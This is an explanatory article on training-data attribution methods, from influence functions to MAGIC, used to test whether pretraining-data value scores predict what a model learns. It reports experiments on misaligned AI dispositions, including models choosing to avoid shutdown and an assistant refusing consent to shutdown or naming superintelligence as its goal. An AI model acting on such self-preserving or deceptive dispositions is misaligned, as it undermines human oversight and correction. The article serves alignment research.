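# Using training-data attribution to check document value scores against what a pretrained model learned

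## What a document's value score claims, and what attribution can test

A value score is a number that a rubric, a language-model judge or a classifier gives to a document for an attribute such as ethical content, toxicity or the way the document depicts AI. Developers of large language models use these scores to decide which web pages a model will train on. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's behavior. Because these estimates come from the trained model rather than from reading the document, they can serve as a check on the scores. For example, if the scores track how text affects a model, the documents that contributed most to deceptive answers should mostly have scored badly.

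A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model works through hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the web. The loss measures how badly the model predicted each token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of text. In post-training, developers tune the model on conversations so that it acts as an assistant.

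A pretrained model can have dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many prompts. Researchers measure them as a rate or an average score. These tendencies can form even though nothing in the pretraining procedure refers to honesty or harm. They come from predicting text, so developers want to control the text.

### How value scores are made

Having a strong language model read every page of a web corpus costs too much, so scoring usually combines an expensive method with a cheaper one. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety rubric that runs from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply it to a sample of public web text and briefly explain each score. They trained a lightweight classifier on 10,000 labelled examples, building it on a model that turns text into a list of numbers. They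 also had a 7-billion-parameter open model apply the same rubric. Each page received the higher of the two scores, because they preferred flagging harmless pages to missing harmful ones. They filtered 600 billion tokens this way.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar pipeline with a finer label. A prompted model graded 3 million web pages, and a balanced selection of them was used to train a classifier that marks each page as safe, topical or toxic under five kinds of harm. The topical label is meant to distinguish pages about a harm from pages that are harmful. Even so, most of the classifier's false alarms were pages that report on harmful events.

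Scoring documents with a classifier takes little compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier from Maini and colleagues' project over 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours. It gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more, the range they treated as harmful.

### Three claims in one number

People read three different claims into a document's value score. The content claim is that the text has the attribute, for example that it contains instructions for fraud or shows an AI lying. Human readers can test this by grading the same pages. The influence claim is that training on the text pushes a model towards a matching disposition. Attribution tests this claim, one document at a time. The selection claim is that choosing data by the score changes how the finished model behaves. Testing it requires training a model on the selected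 data and comparing it with a model trained on everything.

Even the content claim can be badly wrong. Minder and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to regrade 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst score. It rated 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration lookups, spam written for search engines, safety data sheets and source code. Of the documents the classifier had scored 3, 85% received a lower score on regrading. The second grader was also a machine, so these results show disagreement between two models, but a safety data sheet is hard to defend as severe harm. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

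That affects how to interpret the selection experiment in the same paper. Minder and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens while excluding every flagged document from the loss. In moral dilemmas, this model gave the highest priority to learning and creativity, as did the unfiltered one. Only models trained on short moral commentaries about the documents from the start of pretraining put truthfulness and justice first. The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations for why filtering left the top priorities unchanged. Harmful pages may have little effect on a model's values, or the filter may have mostly removed the wrong pages, since the audit suggests that more than half of the documents above the cut-off belonged below it.

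A judge model can also read a text correctly and still miss how training on it affects a model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) worked with Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model). In one run they dropped the 20% of examples that a judge model rated least safe on a 0–5 rubric. In another they dropped the 20% whose gradients were most closely aligned with the gradients of known unsafe responses, which is a simple form of attribution. They then attacked the resulting models with harmful requests followed by an optimized string of characters.

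The attack succeeded against a small Qwen model 47.7% of the time when the model was trained on all the data, 47.3% after the judge's filtering, and 37% after the gradient filtering. Llama and Olmo models showed a similar pattern. But Tulu 3 is a fairly clean dataset, so the judge had to discard a lot of ordinary material to fill its 20% quota, including about 15% of each of three sets of math problems. That is a harder task than finding a few bad pages in raw web text.

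*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict the effects of training data by reading it. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy, became more common. They then asked frontier models to forecast the outcomes from a sample of the data. When asked directly, the forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A more elaborate system reached 0.80. An auditing agent searched the dataset and wrote a report, a reader graded how coherently and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehavior, and a small statistical model combined the grades with base rates. So a dataset's content does contain information about its effects, but strong models recover little of it when asked directly. These forecasts were also for whole datasets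 of 1,000 examples, whereas a value score has to be right about single documents.

### The alignment pretraining study

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the selection claim. It compares versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage with longer and better documents.

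For the filtered version, they removed pages about AI and replaced them with text resampled from the remaining pages. They chose which pages to remove with a keyword blocklist, not a rubric score. The blocklist flagged any page that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". They wanted it to catch all of 230 hand-labelled documents about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds while flagging under 10% of the corpus, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They trained other versions on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned or the aligned action.

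Tice and colleagues told a model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations, and for the other 1,503 they had generated none. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

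| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Pages about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned-AI documents in a short final stage only | 74% | 68% |
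| Unfiltered, plus aligned-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% fits the worry about hostile depictions of AI, but it is the weakest result in the table. It disappears on the held-out questions. After identical post-training, with no system prompt, the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues were also unable to repeat runs with different random seeds. The fall to 9% is much more robust. It also appears on questions without matching documents, and the rate was still only 13% after post-training, so the selection claim holds for this kind of text at this scale.

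The two late-insertion models read about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that read them throughout, but they moved much further. A judge that scores only the text would give the same document the same score in all three runs, so its score can't account for this difference.

### Which documents did the work

The changes in these percentages come from adding or removing many documents at once, so they can't be assigned to any single document. The blocklist removed text about killer robots along with technical papers, and the terms that triggered it most often included "machine learning" and "transformers". The drop from 45% to 31% could come from losing science fiction, research on deceptive AI, or most of what the model would otherwise have known about AI assistants. Likewise, a six-point rise after adding millions of documents could mean that each had a tiny effect, or that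 a small fraction raised the percentage a lot while many of the rest lowered it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that broad categories can hide such opposing effects. They add that the sum of document-level scores need not equal the effect of the group, so even good influence scores may not add up to the numbers in the table.

A side experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that documents with the same attribute can differ in how much they affect a model. In midtraining, they tried fiction with kind, steadfast AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the synthetic documents about high-stakes choices, though both would presumably score well on a rubric for the depiction of AI. The synthetic documents were closer to the test questions and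 had fewer words of plot, and either difference might explain the gap.

Retraining the model without each document in turn could settle the matter only in principle. One run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the 500-billion-token corpus of Minder and colleagues holds roughly 500 million documents, so the full set of runs would take about ten trillion GPU-hours. Ordinary variation between runs would also hide the effect of a single document. Attribution methods instead estimate that effect from gradients, without retraining. They give each document an influence score for one behavior. Below, a positive score means that the document made the behavior more likely.

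A judge might give a strongly negative score to a short story in which an AI lies to its engineers to avoid being shut down, because of how the story depicts AI. Influence scores estimate how much each training document raises or lowers the model's tendency to give deceptive answers. If this story and others like it rank near the top, the value score was a good guide to what this model learned. If the story's influence is close to zero, deleting it would barely change how often the model gives deceptive answers. Its influence could even be negative, perhaps because the lie fails and the other characters condemn it, and then deleting the story would make deceptive answers slightly more common. The top-ranked documents are also worth checking because they may include pages that the judge rated neutral, which no filter built on the score would remove.

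### Contribution and resemblance

Only contributive attribution, which finds the training sources that led the model to produce an output, can test the influence claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, whether or not they were in the training data. Searching the corpus for text that resembles a deceptive answer is a form of corroborative attribution. It would take less compute, but resemblance doesn't show that a document led the model to give that answer.

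In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared whether a passage states a fact with how much training on it changes the model's prediction of that fact. Their model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages by keyword search and ten by an influence method. Keyword search found at least one passage stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, and the influence method did so in 51.5%. They then trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Passages from keyword search raised that probability by 0.83% on average, and passages from the influence method raised it by 2.11%.

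Some of the influential passages make sense. For a question about a person's native language, one passage mentioned only that the person was born in Amsterdam, which is a decent reason to guess Dutch. Others look like errors, such as the top result for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was a podcast page about comics and games. The influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models and later in training, so weaker models may explain some of the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state it.

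The extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which can differ from what the passage contributed when the model first trained on it. Matlin and colleagues point out that text which helped build an ability may add little once the model has it. They also treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture as separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. These differences matter to developers because they apply value scores to the next model's data, while an influence score describes an existing model.

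## How influence scores are calculated

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its behavior would change if one training document were given slightly more or less weight. The formula comes from statistics, and most attribution methods for language models either approximate it or estimate the same quantity in a different way.

### From one document to one behavior

The derivation starts from an idealized model whose parameters minimize the average loss over its N training documents, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. Adding ε times one document's loss to this average, where ε is a small number, gives that document slightly more weight. The parameters that minimize the new total are close to the old ones but predict this document better. Moving them further in that direction would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus by more than it would lower the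 weighted loss on this document.

To find that new minimum we need the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly the loss resists a change to the parameters in each direction. Write d for the gradient of the document's own loss. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the average loss acquires a gradient of HΔ, and the extra weight on the document adds εd. At the new minimum the two cancel:

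HΔ + εd = 0, and therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹d

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes it. The remaining step goes from the parameters to the behavior. A query is the text or measured quantity that stands for the behavior, such as a deceptive answer to a user's question. Write q for the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the query loss by the dot product of q and Δ (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), which comes to −ε qᵀH⁻¹d. A lower loss on the answer means that the model is more likely to give it. Dropping ε and flipping the sign gives a score that is positive when the document made the behavior more likely:

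influence = qᵀH⁻¹d

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. Duplicating the document corresponds to ε = 1/N and deleting it to ε = −1/N, so deleting a document with a score of s should raise the query loss by about s/N.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) derives the formula with this sign and notes that the version that brought influence functions to deep learning has the opposite sign. Anyone who combines scores from two implementations has to check the sign first, because a mistake would present the documents that most discouraged deception as the ones that most encouraged it. The query can be any quantity with a gradient, not only a text, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) explains. If the quantity rises with the behavior, as a log-probability does, its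 negative gradient replaces q.

### A two-parameter example

In a simple example, a model has only two parameters. Its Hessian has 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (2, 0), and document B's gradient is (0, 1).

A plain dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A's score falls to 1 × 2/10 = 0.2 while B's stays at 1, so B now ranks above A.

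Document A has a larger gradient than document B, but it acts on a parameter that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains, so giving A more weight changes the model very little. Giving B more weight changes the model more because few other documents constrain the parameter it acts on. In a language model, the tightly constrained directions tend to be those that affect the loss on a lot of text at once. Without the correction, a document can score highly because it shares these common features with the query, even if it has nothing to do with deception.

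### Why the exact Hessian is out of reach

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so it has about 48 billion billion entries for the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained. The compute needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*). Older methods approximate H⁻¹q through repeated small corrections, without constructing the full matrix. But each correction takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and an accurate answer often needs thousands of them.

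Large networks also pose a mathematical problem, because they have directions in which the loss is flat, and dividing by a curvature of zero is impossible. Networks whose training stops early can have directions of negative curvature too. Grosse and colleagues handle negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. They handle flat directions by adding a constant λ, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction.

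Damping can change the ranking. With λ = 1 in the two-parameter example, A scores 2/11 ≈ 0.18 and B scores 1/2 = 0.5. With λ = 10, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first again. More damping brings the ranking closer to that of the plain dot product.

The product of q and H⁻¹ doesn't depend on the document, so a researcher can compute it once per query and then take its dot product with each document's gradient. This makes large searches possible. The methods below differ mostly in how they approximate H⁻¹ and whether they store the document gradients.

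### Gradient similarity

The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian. It computes the gradients for the query and each document, compresses them, scales them to length 1 and takes their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between the compressed gradients. This has some justification because one small training step on a document changes the query loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of the original gradients.

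A gradient has billions of entries, too many to store for every document in a corpus, so researchers compress it with a random projection. They multiply the gradient by a suitable random matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two shortened lists stays close to that of the original gradients, so they can store each document's list and reuse it for any later query.

Scaling gradients to length 1 also affects the ranking. In the two-parameter example, it removes A's advantage in size, so both documents score 0.71. This keeps documents with large gradients from ranking near the top for every query. But the score then measures only how closely a document's gradient aligns with the query's, and no longer estimates how much the query loss would change.

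### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues used a method named TrackStar for their search through 365 million web passages. It adds two corrections to gradient similarity and handles each document in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, summed over all tokens in the document.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. The optimizer, the program that updates the parameters during training, already keeps an estimate of this, and the division stops a few outlier parameters from dominating the dot product.
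3. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply it by the inverse square root of a matrix R, which stands in for the Hessian.
5. Scale it to length 1.

The query goes through the same steps, and the influence score is the dot product of the two results. Each result includes a factor of the inverse square root of R, so the dot product contains R⁻¹, just as the formula contains H⁻¹.

R is an autocorrelation matrix, built by multiplying every pair of entries in a compressed gradient and summing these products over many examples. R has large values in directions where gradients are usually large, and step 4 shrinks those directions. Sindlinger and colleagues caution that a matrix of this kind only loosely approximates the true Hessian, because it uses the tokens in the training text, whereas the better approximation uses tokens sampled from the model's predictions.

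Chang and colleagues found that searches using a matrix built from training documents alone still returned passages that only shared the format of their queries. They added a second matrix, built from the gradients of the queries, and gave it 99% of the weight when searching web text. The combined matrix downweights whatever the queries have in common. This suits factual queries, which share a template but ask about different facts. If the queries are deceptive answers, however, they also have deception in common, so the correction could remove part of the signal that someone studying a disposition wants to trace.

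### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the enormous curvature matrix for each layer with two small ones, using the structure of the layer's gradient. Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. For one token, each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is one input multiplied by the loss gradient of one output.

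It makes two assumptions to get there. It treats the layers as if they did not interact, which leaves one block of the Gauss–Newton matrix per layer. It then treats the inputs of a layer as statistically independent of its output gradients. Under that assumption the block equals the Kronecker product of two factors: A, the average product of the inputs with each other, and S, the same average for the output gradients. (A Kronecker product replaces every entry of one matrix with a copy of the other matrix, multiplied by that entry.)

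A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its block of the full matrix would have roughly 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Inverting A and S separately is enough to invert their Kronecker product. The full procedure is to run the model over a sample of training text, draw next tokens from the model's own predictions, compute gradients for them, average these into A and S for every layer, and invert both. The inverted factors correct the query gradient, and the dot product of the corrected gradient with each document's gradient gives that document's score.

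EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) reduces the error caused by the independence assumption. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along one of them. K-FAC gets each eigenvalue by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by one of S, which is correct only if inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but re-estimates the eigenvalues by making another pass over the text and recording the average squared size of the gradient along each direction. It then adds the damping. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers and left out the attention layers.

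Studies disagree about how much the correction helps. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that methods closer to the true curvature predict the results of retraining better, with EK-FAC ahead of K-FAC. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also finds that the correction improves influence estimates. However, when Sindlinger and colleagues compared EK-FAC and K-FAC on a small language model, the document rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97 on a small set of queries. In a larger test with four grammatical patterns, an average of 56.1% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC at the same damping, so they left out EK-FAC's extra pass.

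### When the behavior belongs to a fine-tuned model

Both gradients in the formula come from the same model. Value scores usually apply to pretraining documents, but developers mostly care about the dispositions of the assistant they build afterwards. Grosse and colleagues took some queries from conversations with an assistant but computed influence on the pretrained model. This shows which documents make the pretrained model more likely to write the assistant's answers, and doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

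Bao and colleagues extend the formula to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. They assume that fine-tuning lowers the fine-tuning loss while keeping the parameters close to their pretrained values. A pretraining document shifts the pretrained parameters, which changes where fine-tuning starts. The formula therefore contains two inverse Hessians, one for each stage. It takes the query gradient from the fine-tuned model and the document gradient from the pretrained one. To reduce computation, they approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC and score only documents that resemble the query. Scoring only those documents would weaken a test of value scores, because some of the documents worth finding influence a behavior without resembling it.

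### Differentiating through the training run

Every method so far is applied to a model after training, and none has a term for when a document appeared in training. But timing made a large difference in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

A document's effect also depends on when the model trained on it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for following that effect from one training step to the next. Training on the document adds an effect proportional to its gradient. Each later step shrinks the accumulated effect, and does so faster where the curvature is high. In the two-parameter example, if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.05, each step multiplies an existing effect by 0.5 along the first parameter and by 0.95 along the second.

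If the model reads document A on the last step of training, A's effect on the query is 0.1. The same reading of document B has an effect of 0.05, so the ranking matches the plain dot product. If two more steps follow, A's effect shrinks to 0.025 and B's to 0.045, so B ranks higher. If the model reads the document on every step, its effect grows until each step adds as much as is lost to shrinkage, which happens at 0.2 for A and 1 for B. These values equal the scores from the influence formula.

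Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of tracking a document's effect through a long enough training run, even when the loss has many separate minima. This justifies the formula without the idealized model used at the start of the derivation. But a language model is trained on most of its pretraining documents only once or a few times, which is quite different from a long run with many repeats.

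MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computes the effect through the recorded run itself. They treat training as one long function that takes a weight for each document and returns the final query loss. The derivative of that function with respect to a document's weight is the influence, apart from the sign. The algorithm fixes everything random in the run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the documents, and then works backwards:

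1. Compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one step and load the parameters and the batch of documents from that point in the run.
3. For each document in the batch, calculate how much its weight in this step changed the final query loss. With plain gradient descent, this is the document's gradient at that moment, times the gradient carried back from the end, times minus the learning rate.
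4. Carry the query gradient back through the step, so that it now refers to the parameters before the update.
5. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each document's contributions.

Step 3 uses the same kind of dot product as gradient similarity. But the gradient carried back from the end of training already includes the effect of all later training, so the method needs no Hessian approximation.

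Saving the model's state at every step would take far too much storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves a few states and recreates the rest by replaying training from the nearest saved one. For a run of 100,000 steps, one setting of the algorithm would keep roughly 50 states at a time and run the training steps about six times over. The open-source attribution library *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers a variant that saves more states and repeats less work.

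The method also requires that a small change to a document's weight have a roughly proportional effect on the result. Ordinary training routines often don't meet this requirement, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives were frequently infinite. They describe changes to the training routine that help. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps is a simple workaround, though documents the model read before that point then get no score.

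MAGIC scores apply to one model, trained on its data in one order. A developer choosing data for the next model would rather know a document's average effect over many training runs, and could estimate it by averaging MAGIC scores from several runs. Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes several times as much compute as training. MAGIC also requires access to the training run, so when a model is released with only its final parameters, researchers can apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

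SOURCE is a compromise between following every training step and looking only at the final model. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the document gradients as constant within each one. It needs a handful of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a Hessian approximation for each. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows. In their small fine-tuning test, the rank correlation with actual retraining ranged from 0.98 for MAGIC to 0.18 for TrackStar.

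### Sampling nearby models

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid the Hessian. Starting from the trained model, the method generates many slightly different versions of it by taking training steps with random noise added and a pull back towards the original parameters. It records each version's loss on every document and on the query. A document's influence score is the covariance between its loss and the query's loss, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together.

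In the two-parameter example, the sampled values of the first parameter would have a variance of 1/10, because the loss keeps them close to the minimum, and those of the second a variance of 1. The loss on document A changes by twice the first parameter, and the query loss changes by the sum of both parameters, so their covariance is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. For document B, the covariance is 1. The spread of the samples reflects the curvature, so the method doesn't have to calculate it separately. Kreer and colleagues show that the usual damped formula is the leading term of their score.

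The method records losses, so it needs no gradients for individual documents, and it works with any type of layer. Its accuracy depends on how well the samples cover the region around the trained model, which is hard to guarantee in a large network. The score is also defined in terms of the strength of the noise and of the pull, and there is no settled way to choose either. In fine-tuning tests on a 14-million-parameter language model, the method did worse than EK-FAC, and Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling. Their conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), give the current limits as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and a pretraining corpus has thousands of times more tokens.

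Another gradient-free method reverses the test by training on the query text instead of the documents. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of a model towards the query text and another away from it, then rank training documents by the absolute difference in their loss between the two copies. This suits their purpose of finding sources for a text, but a test of value scores also needs the sign of the difference, because without it a story that made deception less likely could rank beside one that made it more likely.

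| Method | What it assumes | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The loss resists change equally in every direction | One compressed gradient per document |
| TrackStar | The autocorrelation of compressed gradients can stand in for the Hessian | One compressed gradient per document, plus the correction matrices |
| K-FAC | Layers do not interact, and a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients | Two small matrices per layer |
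| EK-FAC | Layers do not interact, and K-FAC has found the right directions | The directions for each layer and one stiffness value per parameter |
| SOURCE | Curvature and document gradients stay constant within each segment of training | A few checkpoints, with a Hessian approximation for each |
| MAGIC | Training is repeatable and responds smoothly to document weights | Enough saved training states to replay the run |
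| Bayesian influence functions | The sampled models represent the region around the trained one | The loss on every document and query for each sampled model |

### What the score estimates when training stops early

The influence formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that this minimum is unique, but neither is true of a language model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines what the formula estimates when these assumptions fail.

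In one experiment, researchers trained a network, deleted one random training example, trained again, and compared the change in test loss with the influence function's prediction. They did this for 20 deletions per network. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was −0.55 when they retrained from the original random parameters and 0.22 when they continued from the trained ones. For a 20-layer image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02, respectively. With only 20 deletions each, these numbers are rough, but none of them suggests that the formula predicts the effect of retraining in such networks.

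Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between the formula and retraining to five causes. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained parameters. Damping keeps the parameters near those values. If training stopped early, the network also keeps improving when training resumes, whichever example is removed. These three causes accounted for most of the mismatch in the networks they tested. The other two were much smaller errors in the calculation, which extrapolates linearly and uses an approximate inverse Hessian.

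So the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which Bae and colleagues define as the proximal Bregman response function. Write θˢ for the parameters at the point where training stopped. The function gives the parameters θ that minimize

average divergence from the predictions of θˢ − ε × (loss on the document) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from θˢ)

The first term, a Bregman divergence (hence the name), penalizes changes to the model's predictions on its training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the document being removed, and the third, in which λ is the damping, penalizes moving far from the trained parameters. In effect, the model has to forget one document while changing as little else as possible. When Bae and colleagues ran this optimization directly, the results correlated with the influence estimates at 0.98 for the digit network and 0.81 for the 20-layer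 one.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" argues that this local answer is often more useful. Much of the change from training an unfinished network for longer has nothing to do with the missing example, and the local answer leaves that part out. It is also good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, but it may not match the effect of leaving the document out when the next model trains from scratch.

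The largest language model in their study had two layers, so it's unclear how these gaps look in a model with billions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues checked that EK-FAC matches the local response, but not whether that response captures what happens during pretraining. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a disposition arose through such a change, the documents that triggered it could have low influence scores in the finished model.

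## Turning a disposition into a query

The influence formula needs the gradient of a single number. Researchers usually measure a disposition by sampling answers to many prompts and counting how many a judge marks as, for example, deceptive. A count has no gradient, so they must compute influence on another quantity that rises and falls with the count. A poor choice of quantity can give high scores to documents that have nothing to do with the disposition.

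### One answer

The simplest quantity is the log-probability of one answer a to a prompt x. It is the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of the log-probability of each token given everything before it. The query gradient is

q = −∇ log p(a | x)

Long answers have more terms in the sum, so their scores tend to be larger. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) divides each score by −log p(a | x) to make scores comparable across answers. This doesn't change the ranking of documents for any one answer.

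Grosse and colleagues used this query in 2023 on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models studied with influence functions had about 300 million. Several of their queries came from conversations in which an early AI assistant talked about itself. They searched at least 10 million training passages, and the table describes some of the influential ones.

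| What the assistant did | Passage for the 810-million model | Passage for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to consent to being shut down | Church history that mentions congregations "existing" under their own authority | A science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer is sorry that the crew must leave |
| Named superintelligence and resources as its goals | Minecraft server tips about gathering resources and surviving | An article arguing that a machine with any purpose will want to preserve itself |
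| Planned paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would | The word "paper" repeated over and over | A discussion of AI hiding its abilities until it can protect itself |
| Rejected a deal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody containing the phrase "race to the bottom" | Advice on designing a cleaning robot's objectives so that it does no damage |

The smallest model's top 20 passages for the shutdown query all shared short strings of words with it but had little to do with its meaning. The largest model's top passages had a theme similar to the query's but shared few words with it. One was a story about a man close to death in a desert, which would give a rubric for the depiction of AI nothing to score. For the paperclip and superintelligence queries, the largest model's top passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and a rubric for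 ethical content might well rate such warnings highly.

The table makes the results look tidier than they were. Grosse and colleagues generally left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They couldn't tell whether such scores were errors or real effects.

Even in the largest model, influence scores depended on word order. For a query about the first president of an invented country, training sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and no higher than for a sentence containing the name without the office. A document can therefore describe the right behavior and still score low because its phrases come in a different order from the query's.

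Grosse and colleagues caution that these scores concern the range of responses the pretrained model can produce, not which of them the finished assistant gives. The answers also came from a larger model than any of the four models they studied.

### Many answers

A query can also average the gradients of n answers that show the disposition:

q = (1/n) Σ qᵢ

The influence formula is linear in q, so a document's score for this query is the average of its scores for the individual answers. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning agents, recommends measuring behavior across many situations, because a query built on one situation can overfit to it. With enough varied prompts, matching a phrase in one answer would add little to the score of a page of Minecraft tips.

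Averaging doesn't remove what all the answers have in common. If every deceptive answer is a polite paragraph about money, polite paragraphs about money will score well. The format of an answer can matter even more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the answers to five sets of questions in seven formats, including true/false, multiple-choice letters and structured data, and compared the answers' gradients. The cosine similarity was about 0.4, after a correction for noise, between different question sets in the same kind of format, and about zero between the same questions in different kinds of format. Format mattered more than task from early pretraining through post-training.

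Kim and colleagues measured plain gradient similarity between question-and-answer examples, so the effect may be weaker with a Hessian correction or with web pages as documents. It is still a reason to be cautious about using convenient test questions as queries. For example, Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 two-option questions. These would be easy to use as queries, but the top documents might then be multiple-choice quizzes.

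### Contrast queries

A contrast query subtracts a matched answer without the behavior, a⁻, from one with it, a⁺:

q = −∇[log p(a⁺ | x) − log p(a⁻ | x)]

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, suppose the query gradient is (1, 1) for a deceptive answer and (1, −0.5) for an honest answer to the same prompt. Document A has an influence of 0.2 on both answers, so it makes both more likely without favoring deception, and its contrast score is zero. Document B has an influence of 1 on the deceptive answer and −0.5 on the honest one, so its contrast score is 1.5.

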